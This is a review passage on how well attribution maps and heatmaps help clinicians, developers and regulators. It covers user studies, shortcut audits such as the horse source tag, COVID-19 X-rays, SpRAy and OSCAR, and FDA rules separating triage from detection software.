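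The study has other limitations. Each participant saw only three examinations, and 43 per cent used a mobile phone, whose screen may not show a fine fracture. The heatmap always came before the verdict, so the study does not show how people would have responded to the verdict without first seeing a heatmap.

A recent study of mammograms also used a fixed order. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI advice, and then with advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers found that radiologists followed wrong advice worryingly often. But the heatmaps always came in the third round, so any difference between the last two rounds could come from practice as well as from the heatmaps.

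When people see an explanation may matter too. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians performed best and were best at resisting wrong advice when they saw only the prediction. People relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. These findings concern explanations in general, but they suggest that asking users for their own diagnosis before showing them a heatmap is an easy precaution. It isn't enough, since the 220 physicians also examined each X-ray before they saw the boxes and still accepted most of the wrong advice.

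### Predicting what a model will do

A developer or auditor may want to understand the model well enough to anticipate its errors, rather than get help with the diagnosis. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this kind of understanding in 1,150 people recruited online in 2022 or earlier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most participants also saw an attribution map for each image. They all then predicted the model's answers to seven new images without any maps. Withholding the maps matters because a map can give away the answer. If a method always highlighted the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other, people who saw the maps could score perfectly without understanding anything about the model.

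The researchers used three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network distinguished two families of plants by their leaves. In the third, a network classified foxes as kit foxes or red foxes, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it misclassified half of them.

The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. Results in bold are significantly better than those of people who saw no map.

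| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Conspicuous parts of the image, ignoring the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | **84.8** | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | **83.4** | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0** | **85.0** | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | **74.9** | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5** | 82.6 | 53.7 |

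In the husky task, Grad-CAM helped people discover a shortcut they had not been told about. This seems to contradict the findings on unknown shortcuts, but the task was much easier than most audits. It had only two classes, the model used the shortcut consistently, and the shortcut was a large, visible patch of snow away from the animal. Snow is also easy to name once a map highlights it.

The map of conspicuous regions is a useful control because it does not depend on the model. It brought no improvement on any task, so the benefit of the other maps on the first two tasks did not come merely from seeing a colourful image.

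No method helped people with the fox images. Colin and colleagues first checked whether the maps were less faithful for these images by measuring how quickly the class score fell as the software removed the highest-scoring pixels. This did not explain the failure, and methods that did well on this measure were, if anything, less useful to people. The fox maps were not noticeably more complicated either.

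The tasks did differ in how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. For huskies and wolves, a map may highlight grass in one photograph and snow in another. For the two foxes, it may highlight the ears in both. The user then knows that the ears affected the model's decision, but not whether their length, width or colour did. Colin's group argue that attribution maps stop being useful once the relevant parts look similar enough.

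The argument is persuasive, but its statistical support is limited. The researchers compared six methods on three tasks, and all six failed on the same one, the fox task. Other differences between this task and the other two, such as its high share of errors or a rule too complicated to learn from 15 examples, could also explain the result.

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, made an ideal map. They gave two tasks to people with machine learning experience. In one, participants decided which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one was trained on mislabelled images and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other, participants saw an image with a large blurred area and said whether the blur would change a model's prediction.

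The researchers designed the ideal map themselves instead of generating it with an explanation method. They gave most images with the same correct response the same pattern of highlights, so anyone who noticed the pattern could tell the correct response from the map.

| Maps shown with both examples and questions | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
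| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal map | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Im and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect modest improvements. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ideal map may well have helped. The result does show, however, that a map containing the answer does not make the task easy. Participants interpreted the ideal maps in widely different ways, even though simple rules had generated the maps.

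Participants' comments suggest how maps can distract people. The model almost never changed its answer when it had detected no bus or train in the original image, because blurring part of an image can hide a bus but rarely makes one appear. Among participants without maps, 83 per cent mentioned this rule, compared with only 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, some of whom instead offered elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour. The groups were small, but the rule mattered because the model had found no bus or train in about half of the images.

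In the model selection task, 42 per cent of people with ideal maps mentioned that one model mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 17 per cent of those without maps. But the people with ideal maps did not choose the better model significantly more often. A developer who can describe a fault after seeing the maps may still be unable to predict whether it will affect a particular image.

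### Showing what the model found

A counterfactual image may help users who can't tell what mattered inside a highlighted region. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared counterfactual images with maps that highlight regions. About 120 people without medical expertise saw chest X-rays that a classifier had labelled as healthy or as showing pneumonia. Some saw a version of each X-ray that an image generator had altered so that the classifier's label changed. Others saw a map from LIME or LRP.

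People who saw the altered images predicted the classifier's answers better than those who saw either kind of map, and they reported more trust and satisfaction. A layperson who sees a bright patch over a lung may not know what is unusual about that area, whereas an altered X-ray shows the lung becoming clearer or cloudier.

The advantage of counterfactual images may be smaller for radiologists, who already know what pneumonia looks like and may need only the location. Radiologists may also notice when a generator has produced an unrealistic lung. The comparison therefore supports using counterfactual images for people who don't know which features the model could be using, but it doesn't establish that the images would help an expert find a small abnormality.

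Prototype networks try to provide both kinds of information by matching part of the new image to part of a training image. In 2025, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested one with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar (*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*). The participants estimated the age of a foetus from ultrasound images of its head. They worked through 65 images alone, then repeated the task with the model's estimates, and then with both its estimates and its explanations.

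The model was a version of ProtoPNet that the researchers had adapted to give an age range of about two weeks. The explanation showed the most important prototypes, with heatmaps and boxes marking the parts that matched. Nicolson's group removed weak prototypes from the calculation so that four prototypes accounted for 80 per cent of the model's reasoning on average, instead of 42 per cent.

On average, participants' estimates were wrong by 23.5 days when they worked alone and by 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates. Adding explanations reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this reduction was not significant. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so participants could have done better by copying it. Even with explanations, their estimates fell within its suggested range only 73 per cent of the time.

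Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six of the ten participants improved and four got worse. Two participants' errors fell by 7.1 days each, while two others' rose by more than 4 days. Those who said the explanations had helped generally did improve, so people in this experiment seem to have had some sense of whether the explanations were useful to them. Participants in the X-ray experiment with boxes showed no such awareness, because they rated the two kinds of explanation about equally.

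Participants' comments point to a problem with location as well as with the prototypes. One said the highlighted area improved their understanding, but another objected that the heatmaps and boxes often had nothing to do with the image they were meant to explain. A match between the back of one skull and the front of another may be numerically close inside the network but make no sense to a sonographer. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, not by judging how similar two images look.

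Nicolson's experiment can't show whether the matching training image or the marked location caused any benefit or harm, because participants always saw them together. Separating their effects would require four groups: one given the estimate alone, one the estimate with a location, one the estimate with a similar image, and one all three. The fixed order is another limitation, because participants had already done the task twice before they saw an explanation.

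### Experts and beginners

Beginners may gain most from a marked region because they are more likely to overlook something, and some evidence supports this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* covers an earlier experiment in which annotations on X-rays seemed particularly useful to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Radiologists gained little, probably because they could already find most of the abnormalities.

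In the experiment with 220 physicians, the benefit of boxes over typical X-rays depended on the AI's reported confidence. When the advice was correct, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes only if the AI reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-specialists find a system especially persuasive when it reports high confidence and shows a precise box, and that radiologists are especially sceptical of one that reports low confidence and shows a similar X-ray.

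To imitate a real system, the radiologists also varied the explanations with the confidence level. High confidence came with tighter boxes and classic examples of the disease, and low confidence with looser boxes and subtler examples. The experiment therefore can't show whether physicians responded to the confidence number or to the quality of the explanation. If non-specialists need a tight box because they don't know what to look for inside a loose one, then the precision of the box matters in practice, rather than the stated confidence.

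Beginners also find it harder to reject a misleading map. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, students said they had changed their diagnosis after 23.5 per cent of heatmaps, compared with 14.3 per cent for qualified radiographers. The students' greater willingness to change their minds brought them more harm but no more benefit. When the AI was right, they gained 13 percentage points after all the feedback, slightly less than the radiographers' gain of nearly 15. When the AI was wrong, students lost almost 10 points and radiographers about 4.

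Years of experience are still a poor guide to how an individual will respond to explanations. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether characteristics such as age, clinical experience and opinions about AI predicted which clinicians would do better with explanations. Nothing they knew before the participants saw the explanations was a significant predictor, but with only ten participants, they could have missed all but a very strong relationship. A hospital that wants to know whether heatmaps help its own staff would do better to give each clinician some cases with maps and some without, in random order, and include enough wrong predictions to show which clinicians can reject them.

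## How developers, clinicians and regulators treat location in practice

Developers use highlighted regions to look for faults in a model before release, clinicians use them to judge whether to accept an answer, and regulators decide what a product may show its users. Developers have benefited most from attribution maps, largely because they can test a map by altering the image and rerunning the model.

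### A source tag in horse photographs

The best-known discovery of this kind came from a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on it, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The latter is an older design that summarises many small patches of an image statistically. Both were highly accurate on horses, but the network's maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps peaked in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a small source tag there.

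The researchers confirmed the suspicion with two edits. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's support for "horse" weakened significantly, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". The tag therefore contributed to the older classifier's correct answers and could cause a wrong one by itself.

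The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Measuring accuracy on the test photographs could not reveal the problem, because they came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same tags.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Medical images can contain many shortcuts that are less obvious than a tag in a corner, which is easy to recognise once a map highlights it. In 2020, researchers were reporting AI systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) argued in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that the usual way of collecting training data for these systems was almost ideal for producing shortcuts. If the positive films come from one source and the negative films from another, anything that distinguishes the sources also predicts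 the diagnosis, so a system can succeed by recognising the dataset without learning anything about the disease. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, calls this situation worst-case confounding.

Training involves chance, so the same recipe can produce different models. To account for this, the researchers designed a model representative of those in dozens of studies, made small variations, and audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Performance dropped on new datasets. This suggested that the models had learned shortcuts but did not show which ones, so the researchers used attribution maps together with image generators to find them. According to the summary of this work in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19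 from X-ray Images* (2021), the models used regions outside the lungs to classify most of the images.

DeGrave's group also warn that testing a model on data from elsewhere isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. If the training and test hospitals both put a metal letter on the films of their sickest patients, a classifier that relies on the letter will do well at both.

Some shortcuts in COVID-19 data have no location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each use only one kind of shortcut. If one of them can separate the positive films from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. This method revealed shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Because it tests the data rather than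 a finished model, developers can use it to find shortcuts before they train their own model.

### Sorting maps instead of viewing them one by one

A person who looks at twenty maps may miss a shortcut that appears in a small share of the images. Lapuschkin's group therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes maps for all images of a class and groups similar ones together, so that a person has to examine only the groups.

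SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's maps for horse pictures. The maps in one group highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two groups highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, whose horse classifications had looked sound. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the borders of other pictures. In aeroplane photographs this padding is mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". People had inspected maps for all 20 classes without noticing this shortcut. When the researchers then changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

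The source tag formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps by position. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a watermark that appears in different places across images would probably be split among several groups, none of which would necessarily stand out.

### Comparing three models

Grouping maps still requires a person to recognise the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where nobody can see it. For example, networks can determine a patient's sex from a brain scan using features that clinicians generally can't identify. If most of the training patients with a disease are men, a network may use those features to diagnose the disease.

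The OSCAR method compares the audited model with a reference model, trained for the same task on data balanced between the sexes, and a model that predicts sex. For each model, OSCAR divides the attribution map of every test image into regions, ranks the regions by average score, and takes each region's median rank across all the images. If the audited model uses features related to sex, its ranking should resemble the sex model's ranking more than the reference model's ranking can account for.

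To measure this, OSCAR fits a straight line that predicts the audited model's ranks from those of the reference model, and keeps the errors *e<sub>r</sub>*. It does the same for the sex model, with errors *e′<sub>r</sub>*. The correlation between the two sets of errors is the partial correlation:

$$\rho=\frac{\sum_r e_r\,e'_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_r^2\,\sum_r e_r'^2}}$$

This example uses the invented pneumonia classifier, with "which hospital?" in place of sex. Rank 1 is the most important region. The last column gives each region's product *e<sub>r</sub>e′<sub>r</sub>*, with the products rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 100 per cent.

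| Region | Reference model | Audited model | Hospital model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2% |
| Right lung | 2 | 3 | 2 | −7% |
| Heart | 3 | 4 | 4 | 65% |
| Corner with the letter | 4 | 1 | 1 | 26% |

The partial correlation is 0.80, which correctly suggests that the classifier uses information about the hospital. But Achara and colleagues also map the contributions to locate the shortcut, and in this example the heart would be much brighter than the letter. A region contributes if both models rank it as more important than the reference model predicts, or if both rank it as less important. An example with four regions is extreme, but the same problem can occur with any number of regions. A developer should therefore check the direction of the errors before treating a bright region as the shortcut.

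In one experiment, researchers trained a model to recognise blond hair on photographs of 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. Partial correlations with the sex model were between 0.85 and 0.97. For a model trained on similarly unbalanced chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs, they were between 0.76 and 0.92. When the researchers increased the exceptions to 40 per cent of the training data, the correlation became negative for faces and fell towards zero for X-rays.

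Testing whether a model's internal features contain information about sex would not have distinguished the biased face model from one trained on data balanced between the sexes, because a network can encode information without using it for its answer. A simple classifier could predict sex from the biased model's features with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, and from the balanced model's features with 0.97.

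Achara's group then used the maps to weaken features in regions associated with the shortcut and strengthen those in regions associated with the task. The table gives accuracy for whichever combination of sex and label the model was least accurate on.

| Task and network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 21% | 75% |
| Hair colour, InceptionV3 | 17% | 38% |
| Fluid around the lungs, ResNet-50 | 26% | 30% |
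| Fluid around the lungs, InceptionV3 | 35% | 33% |

When the researchers moved the weights to the wrong places, the first figure stayed at 21 per cent on average, so the locations mattered. Adjusting regions hardly helped on X-rays. Achara and colleagues suggest that fluid appears in different places in different patients, and suspect that sex-related features are spread across the film. If so, no choice of regions would separate the shortcut from the disease.

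The method's significance test is less convincing. It shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 has only 49 cells, which the software stretches over 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Neighbouring blocks therefore have similar values, so the test will tend to overstate how certain the correlations are. The partial correlations stayed similar when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points, which is more reassuring.

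OSCAR also needs roughly aligned images, a label for the suspected attribute and enough data to train a balanced model. It can only test attributes that someone already suspects, such as sex or hospital.

### Tables of named segments

Hinns and Martens group attribution by named part instead of position, so the images don't need to be aligned and a watermark counts as the same item in any corner. A segmentation model finds parts such as "eyes" or "mane" in each photograph, and the software averages the attribution inside each part. It then ranks the parts within each image and averages the ranks over many images.

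To test these tables, they added watermarks to a varying share of the zebra pictures in a training set of zebras and horses. They then measured the watermark's average rank among 12 parts, using test images that all contained the watermark.

| Zebra training images with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5 |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

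The watermark's rank improved sharply when the share of images with watermarks rose from 10 to 15 per cent. The effect on accuracy became clear much later. At 25 per cent, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks, compared with 50 points at 100 per cent. The tables could therefore have helped with the horse photographs, about a fifth of which had a tag. At 10 per cent, the watermark ranked no higher than in a model trained without watermarks, either because the model had not learned the shortcut or because the table missed it.

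The experiment made the search easier than it would be in practice because the researchers told the segmentation model to look for watermarks. For ordinary photographs, they asked ChatGPT to suggest parts characteristic of each class and then edited the list. Such a list is unlikely to include an unexpected shortcut.

The method of averaging can also hide rare features. In 100 photographs of chihuahuas, the segmentation model found teeth in only 26. The teeth had an average rank of 2.7 in those images, close to the eyes at 2.2. When the researchers ranked the teeth last in every image where they were missing, their average rank fell to 7.8, which put them in ninth place. A watermark in a few per cent of images would also rank low on the second average, so a developer should look at both.

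### From a suspect region to a measured effect

Together, these audits suggest a procedure that a developer could apply to the pneumonia classifier:

1. Compute attribution maps for many films and sort them by similarity or by named part, looking for regions that the task doesn't explain.
2. Remove the suspected cue from films that have it, and add it to films that don't.
3. Run the classifier on the original and altered films, and record the change in the score and in the answer.
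4. Repeat this over the dataset, and make equally large edits elsewhere in the films for comparison.

The last step matters because any edit can disturb a classifier. Suppose that covering the letter lowers the average probability of pneumonia from 0.80 to 0.50, and covering an equal area of empty background lowers it to 0.78. The letter itself then accounts for about 0.28 of the drop. If only a fifth of the films had letters, averaging over all films would shrink this effect to less than 0.06, so the developer should calculate it separately for the films with letters.

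An edit to the image should also match the region the model is suspected of using. *Reading Race* (2021) examines networks that identify patients' race from medical images. Five radiologists reviewed Grad-CAM maps, and the researchers then masked each chest X-ray with the smallest rectangle that covered every highlighted pixel and ran the original model again. If a map highlights two opposite corners, the rectangle covers nearly the whole image, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model relied on the corners. The researchers also tested the model on the lungs alone and on everything except the lungs, which is a better way to find out whether the evidence lies in the lungs.

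A developer could work without maps and alter every named part of every image. Hinns and Martens describe an earlier method of theirs that does this and counts how often changing each part changes the model's answer. It measures effects directly, but it is slow, gives no result for some images, and needs carefully designed edits, because simple ones such as blurring often work poorly with large modern models. Maps are a quicker way to decide what to alter first. A developer may never test a shortcut that the maps miss, so it makes sense to use more than one kind.

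### What surgeons wanted to know

A surgeon can't carry out such an audit during an operation. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons what additional information they would want from software that outlines structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw the same still image with five displays in random order. They rated each display for satisfaction, detail, usefulness and how well it conveyed the AI's accuracy and workings, with higher ratings being better.

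| Display | Average of five ratings | Usefulness | Conveys accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 | 3.96 | 4.32 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 | 3.85 | 4.38 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.80 | 3.70 | 4.11 |
| Two similar training images | 3.68 | 3.49 | 3.64 |
| Attribution map | 3.62 | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The attribution map had the lowest average, significantly below both certainty displays but not significantly below the other two. It also got the lowest rating for helping surgeons understand how the AI works, its intended purpose. The surgeons did not rank it significantly above plain outlines with no explanation. One surgeon objected that it showed where the AI was looking but not whether the AI was confident. Others didn't see how it would help with a decision.

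The surgeons were still interested in location. Their favourite display was also a map, and they liked seeing which parts of a boundary were uncertain because they could take more care there or check with another instrument. The software had already outlined each structure, so the attribution map added a second location without showing why it mattered. A map might be more useful with a classifier that gives only a diagnosis.

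The researchers drew all five displays by hand, so the ratings apply to the idea behind each display, not to the quality of any explanation method. One surgeon complained that the attribution map concentrated on obvious boundaries and neglected the more dangerous areas between structures. Covering those areas is a sensible requirement for a future display, but the surgeon was criticising a drawing rather than a method's output. The study also measured preferences on a single image, and surgeons might prefer a different display during an operation.

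### Bird-watchers and parts of birds

Bird-watchers had similar complaints about heatmaps. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) describes interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The researchers showed each user mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of concepts with scores, and prototypes, which matched boxed parts of the user's photograph to parts of other birds.

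Participants disagreed most about heatmaps. Some found them intuitive, but ten criticised them as too coarse or uninformative, often because they highlighted the whole bird. Birders identify a species by a few distinctive marks and wanted the map to highlight these. Others objected that even a precise map would not show why a region mattered, or how to take a photograph the app could identify more easily.

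Fourteen of the 20 people named prototypes as a favourite. They liked the division into parts, which concept lists also offered, but prototypes had the advantage of showing each part in the person's own photograph. This preference is not evidence of faithfulness, since pixels outside a prototype's box can strongly affect the match.

Whether that matters depends on what the user wants. Seven participants said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the app, which requires the highlighted part to be one the model used. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves. A learner can benefit from a box around a distinctive eyebrow even if the model relied on something else, as long as the identification is right. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification could teach the learner a false rule.

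The heatmap was most helpful when it didn't highlight an important region. When the app mistook a marsh wren for a house wren, one participant noticed that the map didn't highlight the areas that distinguish wren species, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow. The participant was comparing two species, and Elisha and colleagues argue that users usually want such comparisons. Which region is useful depends on the alternative. For example, a husky's fur may distinguish it from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why it is a dog and not a cat.

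*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users get more from a heatmap when they can interact with it. The study gave 24 people mock-ups of heatmaps, concepts and prototypes, each in one fixed and three interactive versions. In one interactive version, pointing at a heatmap or prototype displayed the name of the nearest body part, and pointing at a concept marked its place on the bird. Participants found it easier to connect places with meanings in this version than in any other, and they preferred it to the fixed one.

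Another version let participants change the bird, for example by giving it a blue wing, and see how the explanation changed. Twenty participants found this useful for understanding the model, but 12 also found it overwhelming. Six parts with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and the effects of several changes at once were hard to separate. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next, much as a developer would in an audit. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest designing the display to allow only one change at a time. All the participants had academic or research affiliations, so other users might need more guidance.

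### When the words don't match the place

Software can also add words to a map automatically. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) combines concept relevance propagation, which produces a separate map for each internal channel, with GPT-4o, a vision-language model. GPT-4o uses images that strongly activate a channel to name it, and explains how the channel relates to the highlighted area in the new photograph.

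Twenty-one volunteers judged explanations of eight photographs, each with five concepts. In 78 per cent of judgements, they agreed that the concept's name described a common pattern in the example images, but in only 61 per cent they agreed that the description identified the highlighted area of the new photograph. Agreement about the highlighted area was 85 per cent for the most relevant concept and between 52 and 58 per cent for the other four.

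People called the explanation useful in 89 per cent of judgements where they accepted both the name and the area but, going by the published percentages, in only about 35 per cent where they accepted the name but not the area. A poor match between name and area may have made the explanations less useful, but the difference could also arise because some concepts were harder to understand or some volunteers were more critical in general.

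The question was whether the text fitted the highlighted area, not whether the classifier had used it. A fluent writer can make many areas seem to fit. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, one channel responded to parallel wooden sticks, and its map highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers. This may be how the classifier used the channel, but GPT-4o's instructions were to look for shared visual features and things that often occur together. GPT-4o could also report that a concept had nothing to do with the image. To find out whether the fries mattered, someone would have to remove them from the picture and run the classifier again.

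### Triage and detection software

In the United States, whether a radiology product may show a location depends on its purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has separate rules for triage and detection software. Section 892.2080 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers triage software, which moves urgent scans up a doctor's queue, and excludes marking or highlighting a specific location in the original image. Section 892.2070 covers detection software, which directs the clinician's attention to suspicious parts of an image. Section 892.2090 covers software that combines detection with diagnosis and also provides locations.

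The triage rule doesn't give a reason for the restriction, but the evidence for two products the FDA authorised in 2018 suggests one. Viz.ai's stroke software analyses CT scans of the brain and sends an alert to a specialist's phone if it detects a possible blocked artery. The specialist still has to review the scan on a clinical workstation. According to the FDA's announcement, the company compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 scans and provided evidence that specialists were notified sooner. Imagen's OsteoDetect marks the location of wrist fractures on X-rays. Imagen tested the accuracy of those locations on 1,000 images and showed that 24 clinicians detected fractures better with the software than without.

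A triage alert mainly changes when a doctor looks at a scan, whereas a mark changes how the doctor reads it. A mark can reveal a fracture that the doctor would have missed, but it can also distract from a second fracture or make a false alarm more convincing, as the experiments with boxes suggest. It is therefore reasonable to require evidence of how marks affect doctors' readings before a product may display them, not just evidence that the software sorts scans correctly.

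Adding a Grad-CAM map to a triage classifier would not produce good detection software either. For one network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, the map's peak lay inside the radiologists' annotation for 49 per cent of findings at the training hospital and 33 per cent in Vietnam. Software that marked those peaks would have pointed to the wrong spot for at least half of the findings.

The restriction applies only to what the doctor sees, so a manufacturer can still use attribution maps to audit triage software during development. The manufacturer has more reason to do this because the doctor who receives an alert can't see whether the software responded to the lung or to a metal letter in the corner of the image.
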